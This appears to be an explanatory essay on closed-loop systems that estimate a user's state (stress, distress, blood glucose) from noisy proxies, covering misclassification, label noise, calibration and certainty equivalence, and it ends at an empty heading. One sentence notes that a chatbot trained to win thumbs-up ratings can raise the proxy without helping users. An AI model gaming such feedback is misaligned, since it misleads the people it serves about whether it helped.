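# When an AI misreads its user's state and acts on the error

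## How a system estimates its user's state and acts on it

Some machines adjust their behavior to the user's condition. An insulin pump changes its dose as blood sugar changes, a car sounds an alert when its driver looks drowsy, and a chatbot may answer more carefully when a message seems distressed. Each machine measures something related to the condition, which it can't observe directly, then infers the condition from the measurement and acts on the inference. A wrong inference can therefore lead it to give help the user doesn't need or withhold help the user does need. Research on such systems goes by several names, including physiological computing, affective computing and biocybernetic adaptation, but the designs share the same sequence of parts.

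### The parts of the loop

A training program might make its exercises easier when the trainee's heart rate suggests stress. The *user state* is the condition the program should respond to, here stress, which no sensor measures directly. The *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the state, here heart rate from a wrist sensor. A *state estimator* turns the proxy into an estimate or a class. It can be a single line of code that returns "stressed" whenever heart rate exceeds the resting rate by 20 percent. The *policy* is the rule that turns the estimated state into an *action*, such as "if stressed, go down one level". The easier exercise then changes the trainee, and her new heart rate goes into the next estimate. This is a *closed loop*, in which the action changes the user and the user's new measurements determine the next action.

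Some real systems use simple rules to estimate their user's state and respond to it. *A Psychophysiological Model of Firearms Training in Police Officers* reports a study in which ten officers practised in a virtual-reality shooting simulator. Their heart rate rose with the difficulty of the simulation, and the researchers built an adaptive rule from the officers' responses. Fairclough (2008), in *Fundamentals of physiological computing*, describes a system from his own laboratory that estimated mental effort as a weighted sum of breathing rate and eye-blink frequency and adapted when the sum passed a threshold. Other systems are more elaborate. Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, in *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, describe a pipeline that removes artifacts such as eye blinks from a brain signal, extracts features and classifies them. The result goes to a policy derived from a partially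 observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when both the present state and the effect of an action are uncertain.

Engineers disagree about when a loop counts as closed. *Sleep Modulation* (2025), a review of devices that stimulate people during sleep, reserves the term for systems that use feedback on the result to adjust the stimulation. It excludes devices that simply stimulate whenever they detect a given state. Closed loops are uncommon by that standard. The review cites a survey of 148 studies on sleep and stimulation, in which 20 used closed-loop methods. A wider definition that includes the simpler devices is more useful for tracing errors, because each stimulation may change the person whose state the device reads next. Schultz and Maedche (2023), in *Biosignals meet Adaptive Systems*, compare user and system to an oscillating circuit, in which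 the system adapts to the user while the user learns to moderate the signals that drive it.

### How excitement becomes stress

Suppose the trainee's resting heart rate is 70 beats per minute, which puts the threshold at 84. She is close to solving a hard exercise and enjoying it, and her heart rate reaches 95. The estimator returns "stressed". This is a *misclassification*, which means that the estimator has assigned the user to the wrong state. The policy then lowers the difficulty, as designed. The new exercise is dull, and her heart rate falls to 80. The log now shows stress, an intervention and relief. It looks the same as the log of a successful episode, because the heart rate of a trainee who really was stressed could have followed the same course.

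Fairclough uses a classification by the psychophysiologist John Cacioppo and colleagues to explain why psychological states are hard to infer from bodily measures. A one-to-one relation, in which a measure changes with only one psychological state, would be ideal for control, but well-tested cases are very rare. Far more often, one measure responds to several states, or several measures respond to several states at once. Systolic blood pressure, for example, rises when a person is excited, frustrated or stressed. Fairclough imagines a tutoring program that infers frustration from blood pressure and so interrupts a learner who is happily absorbed in the task. Blood pressure lacks what he calls diagnosticity, the ability to pick out one state and stay unaffected by related ones.

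Heart rate also responds to physical exertion, not just psychological state, and falls slowly after exercise. In the game experiment in *Improving Challenge/Skill Ratio in a Multimodal Interface by Simultaneously Adapting Game Difficulty*, players who had just finished a physically harder level still had a raised heart rate when they started an easier one. In healthy people, heart rate typically drops by 15 to 20 beats per minute in the first minute of recovery. This lag matters more when a program repeatedly measures and adjusts than when it takes a single reading. A program that checks every ten seconds will find the heart rate still high after its first intervention and lower the difficulty again.

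Further measurements can improve the estimate. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop*, a 2026 study of an adaptive exercise game, cites earlier work on arm rehabilitation in which physiological signals alone gave an accuracy of about 60 percent. Adding task performance and movement data raised it to 82 to 89 percent. The training program could likewise check whether the trainee's answers are correct before it treats a fast pulse as a sign that the trainee needs help.

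### Three faults that look alike

A *wrong estimate* is the fault in the episode above: the trainee was excited and the program classed her as stressed.

A system can take a *wrong action* even when its estimate is correct. If a trainee is stressed because an exercise is slightly beyond her, but she is learning from it, lowering the difficulty relieves the stress and also stops the learning. Fairclough points out that frustration and anger can motivate a learner, and that anxiety or fatigue can warn the operator of a dangerous machine, so he advises designers to let people experience a negative state before the system responds. Even with patients who have a brain injury or disease, a system can wait before making a task easier. *Multimodal Sensing and Digital Biomarkers in Virtual Reality-Based Cognitive Rehabilitation* suggests that someone who performs accurately but with effort might stay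 at the same difficulty and get more time, while signs of fatigue or overload could trigger a simpler task or a pause.

An estimate can be correct but too coarse to act on. A learner can disengage because the task overwhelms her or because it bores her, and the two cases call for opposite changes in difficulty. An estimator that returns only "disengaged" may be right every time and still not give the system enough information to choose between them. In *Affective Computing*, Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that slows down when it detects frustration and many errors. She noted that distress without playing errors is harder to respond to, because it might come from a moving requiem, a stuck key or a need for more information. *Adaptation accuracy*, the share of a system's actions that were right for the user, is therefore distinct from the share of states that the estimator classified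 correctly.

With an *improved proxy*, the measurement gets better while the state stays the same or worsens. The training program can lower heart rate in every session by setting very easy exercises, and the trainee will be as stressed as before when the real work begins. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* (2026) finds this fault in headbands and similar devices that reward a bodily signal during meditation. The intended result is something like less habitual distress, which no current wearable can measure. The available signals, such as heart rate variability, skin conductance and breathing rate, all have many causes, so a user can learn to produce the rewarded signal in ways unrelated to meditation. For example, slow breathing alone will shift heart rate variability. The paper accepts that there is reasonable evidence for neurofeedback for attention deficit disorder, which has the same architecture,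 so it does not object to feedback training in general.

A more accurate sensor may correct a wrong estimate of the user's state, but it won't fix a bad policy for acting on that estimate. If the sensor only measures the same proxy more precisely, it also won't show when an action has improved the proxy but not the outcome. Detecting that requires measuring the outcome separately.

### Counting the errors

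Counting misclassifications requires a *reference label*, the value that the evaluator treats as the true state, such as the trainee's own report of stress. A *false positive* is a moment when the estimator returns "stressed" and the label is "not stressed". A *false negative* is the reverse. *Sensitivity* is the share of stressed moments that the estimator detects, and *specificity* is the share of unstressed moments that it classifies as unstressed. *Positive predictive value* is the share of moments flagged as stressed in which the person really was stressed. Someone who receives the interventions mostly experiences the estimator's accuracy as this last share, which depends on how common the state is as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

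Fairclough uses "false alarm" and "miss" a little differently, to mean disagreements between the system and the user's own perception of her state. He considers false alarms potentially more damaging than misses, especially when they trigger an action that the user notices and doesn't want. Frequent monitoring produces more false alarms. An estimator with 95 percent specificity that checks a calm trainee every ten seconds will raise about 18 an hour.

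An early prototype provides real numbers. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2004), in *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State*, tested a message scheduler for soldiers on twelve men who led a platoon through a virtual city while radio messages came in. After each message, two gauges based on brain signals estimated whether the participant had had the attention to take it in, and the scheduler could repeat the message if he had not. For messages that required a response, the experimenters recorded whether he answered properly, and that record can serve as the reference label. Participants acknowledged 72.5 percent of these messages the first time. The scheduler repeated 71.6 percent of the messages they missed and 23.7 percent of those they had acknowledged. At those rates, 1,000 messages would divide like this:

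| | Scheduler repeated it | Scheduler did not repeat it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant missed the message | 197 | 78 | 275 |
| Participant acknowledged the message | 172 | 553 | 725 |

Sensitivity is 71.6 percent and specificity is 76.3 percent. The positive predictive value is 53 percent (197 of 369), so nearly half of the repeats went to someone who had already acknowledged the message. Overall, the scheduler agreed with the label 75 percent of the time, and one that never repeated anything would have agreed 72.5 percent of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, since a missed order can harm a soldier far more than a repeated one, but it shows that a single accuracy figure is not very informative.

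The label may also be wrong. Dorneich and colleagues point out that a participant may say "acknowledge" automatically, without having understood the message, in which case the repeat was justified. Their data don't show how often this happened and how often the scheduler misread the participant. Participants understood the messages better with the scheduler on when workload was high, though they took longer to reach their objective, partly because they paused at the warning tones. The experiment compared the scheduler only with having no scheduler, so some of the benefit may have come from hearing messages twice, however well the scheduler chose them.

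### Where the loop came from

The idea took shape in aviation. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center worried that people who merely supervise automated equipment stop paying attention. In the late 1980s Comstock, Harris and Pope, in *Physiological Assessment of Task Underload*, stated the goal as detecting operator states that demonstrably degrade performance, and then intervening. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built such a loop. They recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity at the scalp, and computed an index of engagement from the power in three frequency bands:

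$$\text{engagement index} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

The computer handed the task to the person when the index fell and took it back when the index rose. Pope and colleagues compared candidate indices by how the loop behaved. A good index should make the loop stable under this rule and unstable under the reverse rule, and the formula above did best. The test is ingenious because it needs no reference label, but it shows only that switching the task moves the index. Any signal that rises when a person takes over the controls would pass, whether or not it tracks engagement.

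The original experiment had six subjects. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated it with 36 and again found that only this index produced consistently more switching under the stabilising rule. Technical problems left performance data for only 18 people, six per index. Their tracking error was slightly lower under that rule, 11.07 against 12.03. The improvement did not depend detectably on which index drove the loop, even though the other two indices had produced no consistent pattern of switching. The comparison between indices had little statistical power with so few people, but it does not support the view that better estimates of engagement caused the better tracking.

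In the same year, Picard extended the aim from alertness to emotion in a report from the MIT Media Laboratory. She defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions", and she already listed the rise in heart rate during exercise as one obstacle to recognising an emotion from the body. In the early 2000s, the Augmented Cognition program of DARPA, the American military research agency, funded prototypes meant to relieve overloaded soldiers, including the message scheduler.

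All these loops depend on inferring a psychological state from a bodily measure. In a 2009 review in *Interacting with Computers*, Fairclough called this step the psychophysiological inference and argued that there is no "gold standard" to check it against. Self-report is the best approximation available, but it is open to bias and captures only what a person can put into words. Inducing emotions in the laboratory is also imperfect, because frustration over a hard maths test may differ from frustration over a mouse that lags. An algorithm that appears to recognise emotions may therefore only be distinguishing between experimental manipulations.

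### The same loop in current systems

Systems with these parts are now used well outside the laboratory, and their proxies vary widely in how closely they track the user's state. Schultz and Maedche observe that a glucose sensor connected to an insulin pump forms a loop of this kind. Its proxy is a chemical measurement of nearly the thing that matters. Brain stimulators adjust their output to a biomarker, a measurable sign of disease or symptoms. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) distinguishes a person in the loop, who changes the settings directly, from a person on the loop, who monitors logs and alerts. The person on the loop depends on records that can make a misreading look like a success, as with the excited trainee.

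Powered prostheses use muscle or nerve signals to estimate the movement the wearer intends, while the wearer learns to produce signals that the device decodes well. When the device adapts too, it is hard to tell afterwards how much of the change came from each. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) offers a proof that, when the decoder changes over time and the analyst fits the user's behaviour from finite stretches of data, a user who changed and a user who never did can yield identical estimates.

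Driver monitors infer attention or drowsiness from gaze, eyelids or steering, and Stephens and colleagues envisage a semi-autonomous vehicle that tracks its operator's mental state to judge whether they can take back control. A chatbot service may estimate distress, intent or, in some cases, age without a sensor on the body, using the user's words and habits of use. It may then change its answer, impose a restriction or refer the user to help. Developers also use a thumbs-up as a proxy for whether an answer helped the user, and a model trained to get more of them can fail in the same way as the meditation headband.

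## Theory: what a model learns from noisy proxies

A company that wants its chatbot to estimate distress from users' messages needs examples to train on. It might ask a few thousand users to fill in a short questionnaire, label each user "distressed" or "not distressed" according to the score, and train a model to predict the label from the messages. Some labels will be wrong, because a distressed person may understate her distress and a contented one may score as distressed after a poor night's sleep. This disagreement between the label and the true state is called *label noise*. Its effect depends on both how many labels are wrong and which ones.

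### Kinds of label noise

*Uniform noise* flips every label with the same probability, regardless of the person or her state. A clerk who enters the wrong code on one form in fifty produces this kind of noise. *Class-dependent noise* flips labels at one rate for people who are in the state and at another for people who aren't. The noise in distress questionnaires probably has at least this much structure, since more people hide distress than feign it.

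*Instance-dependent noise* varies with the person or the situation. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) give the example of a blurred image, which annotators mislabel more often than a sharp copy. A user who writes tersely may also under-report on questionnaires, and a stress label based on heart rate will be wrong more often just after the wearer climbs stairs. Im and Grigas think real noise generally depends on both the instance and the true class, and they cite a 2021 statistical test by Chen and colleagues that counts against the class-dependent model on real datasets. The class-dependent case is still the place to start because it has an exact solution.

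### How the threshold moves

Let $q$ be the true probability that a user who writes certain messages is distressed. Let $a$ be the share of undistressed users with the false label "distressed", and $b$ the share of distressed users with the false label "not distressed". A "distressed" label can come about in two ways. Either the user is distressed and the label is right, which has probability $(1-b)q$, or she isn't and the label is wrong, which has probability $a(1-q)$. Adding them gives

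$$P(\text{label is "distressed"}) = (1-b)q + a(1-q) = a + (1-a-b)\,q.$$

A flexible model with plenty of data learns this quantity in place of $q$, because the label is all it has to predict.

Suppose that 5 percent of undistressed users and 40 percent of distressed users are mislabeled, so $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.40$. The model then learns $0.05 + 0.55q$, where $q$ is the true probability of distress. For a user with a 75 percent chance of distress, it returns $0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.75 = 0.4625$, or about 46 percent. If the policy is to act above 50 percent, the system classes her as not distressed and does nothing. The model's output exceeds 50 percent only when the true probability exceeds $0.45/0.55$, or about 82 percent, so the system wrongly fails to act for users whose true probability is between 50 and 82 percent.

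| True chance of distress | Learned, if 20% of all labels are flipped | Learned, if $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 75% | 65% | 46% |
| 95% | 77% | 57% |

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that, under class-dependent noise, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best classifier for the true ones only in its threshold. The noise doesn't change how users rank, so lowering the cut-off from 50 to 32.5 percent fully corrects the decisions in this example. If the two noise rates were swapped, the errors would be false alarms, and a user with a 25 percent chance of distress would score 54 percent. These results require $a + b$ to be less than 1. At exactly 1, the learned probability is the same for everyone, and the labels carry no information about the user's state.

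Uniform noise leaves the 50 percent line where it was, as the middle column shows, but it moves every other line. A company that worries more about misses than false alarms might act on any user whose probability of distress is above 20 percent. With 20 percent uniform noise, the learned probability never falls below 20 percent, so the system would act on everyone with any chance of distress. The result for the 50 percent line also assumes a flexible model. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a proof by Long and Servedio that uniform noise can reduce some common methods for training linear classifiers to something like random guessing.

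### Noise that depends on the person

Menon and colleagues show that the same formula holds when $a$ and $b$ differ from one instance to the next, so each user has her own threshold. Suppose a terse writer has a 75 percent chance of being distressed, and users like her mislabel their own state at the rates above. An effusive writer has a 50 percent chance, and users like her always answer accurately. The model assigns the terse writer 46 percent and the effusive one 50 percent. This ranks them in the wrong order, which no single cut-off can correct.

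It is also impossible to discover the problem from the labels. A learned probability of 46 percent could mean a 75 percent chance of distress with a lot of under-reporting, or a 46 percent chance with perfect labels. Both produce the same data, however many users fill in the questionnaire. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls the noise rates "unidentifiable" in this setting. Instance-dependent noise is the hardest kind to correct because each kind of user has three unknowns (the true probability and two error rates) and only one observable number.

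Im and Grigas showed that, without clean labels or strong assumptions, even the best method's worst-case error contains a constant proportional to the average noise rate, and more noisy data will not remove it. *Label Noise* (2024) shows that training as if the labels were clean is nearly optimal under instance-dependent noise. This worst-case result means that no method does much better across all the problems the theory allows, but every method may still do badly. A company that knows something definite about who under-reports can still use that knowledge.

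Some instance-dependent noise is less harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that the 50 percent line doesn't move if the errors at each instance are equally likely in both directions and have a probability below one half. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the ranking is preserved when labels are least reliable for the most ambiguous cases. The errors of annotators guessing at borderline photographs might meet those conditions. The errors caused by people concealing distress probably don't, because they run in one direction and may be most common among people who are severely distressed.

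Researchers get around the impossibility by adding assumptions. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar instances have similar noise rates. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides the features into a part that causes the true label and a part that contributes to the errors, and proves that finding the second part is enough to recover the noise. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) argues that the assumptions behind earlier methods are hard to verify or fulfil. This objection seems especially strong for user states, because checking how reporting errors vary between people requires knowing who was actually distressed.

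Where a small set of trusted labels exists, using it is a better solution. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, set aside 5,000 correctly labelled images from a collection of 50,000. They trained a small network on those images to correct the labels of the rest. The network uses each image's features as well as its noisy label, so the correction can differ from image to image. A distress estimator has no labels known to be correct. The best substitute would be a more careful measurement of a subset of users, such as a long clinical interview, but that is still a proxy with errors.

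### Noise in the test

Developers usually test a model on labels from the same source as the training labels. Suppose the errors are random and flip 20 percent of the test labels. A model that is right about the true state 90 percent of the time will agree with the label when both are right ($0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$) and when both are wrong ($0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$), so it scores 74 percent. A perfect model scores 80 percent. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the general relation for $k$ classes, where $A$ is the true accuracy, $\tilde{A}$ the measured accuracy and $\epsilon$ the share of flipped labels:

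$$\tilde{A} \approx (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{k-1}(1-A).$$

If the noise rate is known, the developer can solve this for the true accuracy. Even if the rate is unknown, the better model still scores higher on a large enough test set, though the gap between these two models has shrunk from 10 points to 6.

Systematic errors in test labels can make a less accurate model score higher than a more accurate one. The stress estimator in the training program returned "stressed" whenever heart rate passed 84 beats per minute. Suppose an evaluator labels the test data with the same rule, and the rule is wrong in 20 percent of moments because the trainee is excited or has just exercised. A model that copies the rule scores 100 percent, though it is right about the trainee 80 percent of the time. The developer would discard a model that always identified stress correctly, because it would score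 80 percent.

This makes a very high score a bad sign. If a fifth of the labels are randomly wrong, no model can reliably exceed 80 percent on fresh data. A model that scores 95 percent must be predicting some of the errors, unless the developer overestimated how many labels are wrong. Validation studies are needed to measure how far real proxies disagree with the states they stand for.

### When the state is rare

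Even a good estimator tested on perfect labels can produce mostly false alarms if the state is rare. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 conversations involve a distressed user, and the estimator has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. It detects 180 of the 200 distressed users and misses 20. It also flags 5 percent of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. Only 180 of its 670 alarms are right, or about 27 percent. In general, with prevalence $\pi$,

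$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

The same estimator would be right in 95 percent of its alarms in a laboratory study where half the participants are distressed. The company would have to raise specificity to about 98.2 percent, at the same sensitivity, to make even half of the live alarms correct. As with the message scheduler, overall accuracy is a poor guide, because in the live service this estimator is 94.9 percent accurate and one that never raises an alarm is 98 percent accurate.

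Label noise does more damage when the state is rare, because false labels from the large undistressed group outnumber the true ones. At the rates used earlier, 120 of the 200 distressed users and 490 of the 9,800 others would get the label "distressed", so four in five of those labels would be false. A perfect detector tested against the labels would appear to have a sensitivity of 20 percent.

### Training that allows for the noise

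If the developer knows $a$ and $b$, she can change the training so that the model learns $q$ after all. Natarajan and colleagues did this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Write $\ell_D$ for the penalty a prediction would get if the user were distressed and $\ell_N$ for the penalty if she weren't. When the label is "distressed", the corrected penalty is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,\ell_D - b\,\ell_N}{1-a-b},$$

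and when it is "not distressed", $a$ and $b$ change places and so do the two penalties. Averaged over the random errors in the labels, the corrected penalty equals the one the true state would have given. The cost is in the denominator. As $a + b$ approaches 1, each label has a larger and more erratic influence, so the model needs more data. Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method that weights mistakes on the two labels differently, which has the same effect as moving the threshold to 32.5 percent. On synthetic data their methods stayed above 88 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

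Forward correction, a widely used related method, applies the derivation above during training. The model estimates the true probability as $p$, and the training program converts this to $a + (1-a-b)p$ before comparing it with the label. With unlimited data, the best fit is $p = q$. After training, the developer drops the conversion and uses $p$ directly.

For years the main objection to these methods was that nobody knows the noise rates. Developers can estimate them from noisy data if there are *anchor points*, cases whose true class is certain. If some messages came only from distressed people, and 60 percent of those people had the label "distressed", then $b$ would be 40 percent. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out that a bad probability estimate at a single point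 can spoil the result of the usual estimators. Their method instead selects the cases most likely to belong to a class, requires a minimum number of them, and counts their labels. They give what they believe is the first bound on the error of such an estimate for a finite sample. The random part of the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, but a bias remains if the group includes cases from other classes.

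That bias could be serious for psychological states, which rarely have anchor points. Suppose that only 90 percent of the people who send the most alarming messages are distressed. The share labeled "distressed" would be $0.05 + 0.55 \times 0.9$, or 54.5 percent. The developer would then estimate $b$ at 45.5 percent when it is 40, because she would mistake ambiguity in the messages for error in the questionnaire.

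Forward correction can fail even when the exact noise rates are known. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) used it with the true rates and trained image classifiers for a long time. Accuracy on clean test images rose early, then fell until the corrected model was no better than an uncorrected one. They attribute this to a large network eventually memorising its finite set of labels. In the distress example, the corrected penalty for a single user is smallest when $p$ is 0 if the label is "not distressed", and when $p$ is 1 if the label is "distressed". The correction relies on averaging over many similar users, so it stops working when a network can fit each user's label separately.

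Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, tried to counter the memorisation. Their method asks which true class most probably produced each label, given the noise rates and the model's current estimate. If the model gives a user a 75 percent chance of distress and her label is "not distressed", the chance that she is distressed after all is

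$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.40}{0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.95} \approx 0.56.$$

The method would push the model only gently towards "distressed", because 56 percent is barely ahead of 44. On a standard set of small photographs with 80 percent uniform noise, forward correction with known rates reached 68.4 percent accuracy after full training, or 72.0 percent with early stopping. The new method reached 75.4 percent with known rates and 71.6 percent with rates estimated from the noisy labels, a drop of nearly four points even though the noise was of the kind the method assumes.

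These results come from experiments on photographs, where researchers could corrupt good labels at a chosen rate and then check the model against the original labels. They are good evidence of how the algorithms behave. It is unclear whether the gains would carry over to detecting distress or stress, because the label noise there probably depends on the person and there are no clean labels to measure the gains against.

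### Calibrated to the label

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among users it gives a 46 percent probability of distress, 46 percent should be distressed. Developers check this by grouping users with similar scores and comparing the average score with the share of positive labels. The distress model trained on noisy labels passes this check perfectly, since 46 percent of the users it scores at 46 percent are labeled "distressed", but 75 percent of those users are actually distressed. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that a model that fits its data ideally is miscalibrated to the true label if trained without correction, and calibrated to it if trained with the right correction.

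Adjusting a trained model's confidence using noisy labels can make that confidence less accurate. Penso took networks that classify chest X-rays and flipped 20 percent of the labels in the set used for adjustment. The standard technique, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant to make it more or less confident. Before adjustment, the average gap between confidence and true accuracy was between 1.9 and 4.6 percentage points, depending on the network. After adjustment on the noisy labels, it was about 12. The formula for measured accuracy predicts nearly the same gap. The networks were right about 66 percent of the time but would score about 53 percent against the noisy labels, so the procedure lowered their confidence by roughly the difference.

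Penso corrected the measured accuracy within each group of similar scores before choosing the constant. This reduced the gap to about 1.5 points, as good as adjusting on clean labels. It is easier than correcting the training because it requires only the average noise in each group, not a judgement about each label. But it assumes that, among inputs of the same true class, label errors don't depend on the input.

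When that assumption fails, correcting with an accurate average rate can still give the wrong answer for every individual. Suppose that terse users hide distress on the questionnaire 60 percent of the time and effusive users 20 percent, so the average is still 40 percent. Now take one user of each kind, each with a 75 percent chance of distress. The model can tell them apart by their writing, so it learns 31 percent for the terse user and 61 percent for the effusive one. Correcting both with the average rate gives 48 percent and 102 percent, which leaves the terse user still below the line. If the model couldn't tell from the messages who was terse, it would have learned 46 percent for both, and the correction would have returned the right answer, 75 percent.

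## Theory: what happens when the estimate drives the action

A wrong label or a misplaced threshold does no harm until a system acts on it. In a closed loop, the error can then shrink, persist or grow. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system using measurements of it, defines exactly when it is safe to act as if an estimate had no error.

### Treating the estimate as the truth

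Let $x$ be the distance between the user's state and its target, and $\hat{x}$ the system's estimate of that distance. An action $u$ moves the state to $x+u$, and the cost is the square of whatever distance remains. If the estimation error averages zero whatever the estimate happens to be, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x+u)^2\right] = (\hat{x}+u)^2 + \text{variance of the error}.$$

The action appears only in the first term, so the best choice is $u=-\hat{x}$. The same action would be best if the estimate were certain to be right. A noisier sensor makes the outcome worse but doesn't change the best action. Engineers call this property *certainty equivalence*.

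The property holds over many steps under three conditions. The dynamics must be linear, so that twice the action has twice the effect. The noise must be Gaussian, following a bell curve. The cost must be quadratic, so that a miss of 20 counts four times as much as a miss of 10, in either direction. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets out the theorem, called the *separation principle*. A designer can find the best rule for a state she can see, build the best estimator separately, and feed its estimate into the rule. No other rule using the same measurements will do better. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction, weighting each by its reliability.

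The controller's actions don't affect how uncertain the estimate is. This made the single step easy, and the proof relies on it too. The theorem is still harder to prove than it looks. According to *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011), some early treatments overlooked that a nonlinear control rule can make the whole system non-Gaussian.

### Why users rarely fit the theorem

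People's responses are often nonlinear. Electrical stimulation that works by activating nerves has no effect below the activation threshold. According to *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, a response may even reverse direction as the dose rises. Patients also differ from one another, and each changes over time.

Errors in opposite directions rarely do equal harm. Low blood glucose can make a person lose consciousness, while moderately high glucose does its damage slowly. Suppose a controller's estimate is equally likely to be 20 mg/dL too high or 20 too low, and the designer penalizes the squared deviation from the target three times as heavily when glucose ends up below it. The controller then minimizes the expected penalty by aiming 10 mg/dL above the target. With a perfect sensor it would aim at the target, so the best action depends on the size of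 the estimate's error.

Some states are categories rather than points on a scale. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medication. She may have forgotten, become confused, had side effects or decided to refuse the drug. If there is a 40 percent chance that she forgot, and every other explanation is less likely, the best single guess is that she forgot. A system that treats this guess as true will send another reminder, which is the wrong response 60 percent of the time.

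It could ask her instead, but it has no reason to if its policy treats the estimate as the truth. The engineer Feldbaum pointed out that a controller under uncertainty must both move the state towards the target and probe it to inform later actions. Bar-Shalom and Tse later argued that, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds exactly when the controller's actions can't affect the accuracy of later estimates. When actions do affect that accuracy, control theorists say they have a *dual effect*.

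*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Corva, 2026), describes this history and works through a small example. The sensor's noise has variance $1+x^2$, so measurements get noisier as the state $x$ moves away from zero. If an action moves the state to 2 instead of leaving it at 0, the noise variance is 5 instead of 1, and the filter's weight on the next measurement is 2/7 instead of 2/3. A wrist sensor could behave similarly during exercise, because telling the wearer to move her arms faster would also make her pulse harder to read. Corva adds that Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in one direction of the classical proof, and that certainty equivalence can sometimes hold despite a dual effect.

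A better estimator doesn't solve this problem. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) studies systems in which the control input changes what the sensor can detect. In these systems, the Kalman filter still gives the best possible estimate, but the best action is no longer a linear function of it. In an example from *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), the standard rule sets an input to zero because that input is penalized and doesn't move the state. The controller then loses the measurement that the input would have made possible.

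The theorem also assumes that the error averages zero. A miscalibrated sensor violates this assumption, and feedback based on its readings then pushes the user's actual state away from the target.

### A sensor that reads 40 too low

Suppose an insulin pump aims to hold a patient's blood glucose at 110 mg/dL, and a fault makes every reading 40 too low. When the fault begins, the true level is 110 and the reading is 70. The controller cuts the insulin to let the level rise. If each step closes half the gap between the reading and the target, the episode goes like this:

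| Step | Reading in the log | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 110 |
| 1 | 90 | 130 |
| 2 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 105 | 145 |
| Eventually | 110 | 150 |

The log shows a dangerous low, a prompt correction and then a steady reading on target. In fact, the patient was fine at the start and has had high glucose ever since. If the sensor instead read 40 too high, the log would still settle at 110, but the true level would be 70, close to a real low. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* likewise describes how readings that are too high increase the risk of low glucose, and readings that are too low increase the risk of high glucose.

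A stronger controller passes on more of the sensor error. Suppose it lowers glucose by $K$ mg/dL for every mg/dL by which the reading exceeds the target. A share $1/(1+K)$ of any steady disturbance in the body, such as a rise in glucose from illness, remains after the correction, and a share $K/(1+K)$ of any steady sensor error ends up in the patient's true level. With $K=1$, both shares are one half. With $K=9$, the controller removes 90 percent of the disturbance but passes on 90 percent of the sensor error. The two shares add up to one, so no choice of $K$ reduces both. Many controllers also use *integral action*, which *Physical AI* (2026) explains as accumulating the gap over time and adding a correction based on the total. In a stable loop, this removes any steady gap between the reading and the target, so a steady sensor error of 40 mg/dL shifts the patient's true level by the full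 40 mg/dL.

An offset of 40 is larger than usual. *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor* compared one sensor with blood samples from ten people with type 1 diabetes and found an average error of about 12 percent, or 18 mg/dL at a true level of 150. The largest part was calibration error (a wrong offset or scale), which is the kind that feedback passes on.

*Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* (Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton, 2017) found the same effect in a simulation. It modelled 43 commercial meters and had simulated patients on insulin pumps rely on them for 30 days. Meters that read systematically low led to higher HbA1c, a blood marker of average glucose over recent months, and meters that read high led to lower HbA1c. The bias also changed the number of episodes of severely low blood glucose. The patients were simulated, but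 using the same random events in each run isolated the effect of the meter, which would be difficult with real patients.

No one can detect the fault from the log, because every number in it comes from the faulty sensor. A finger-prick test would show the fault immediately, but no test for psychological states is as reliable.

### Steps in the wrong direction

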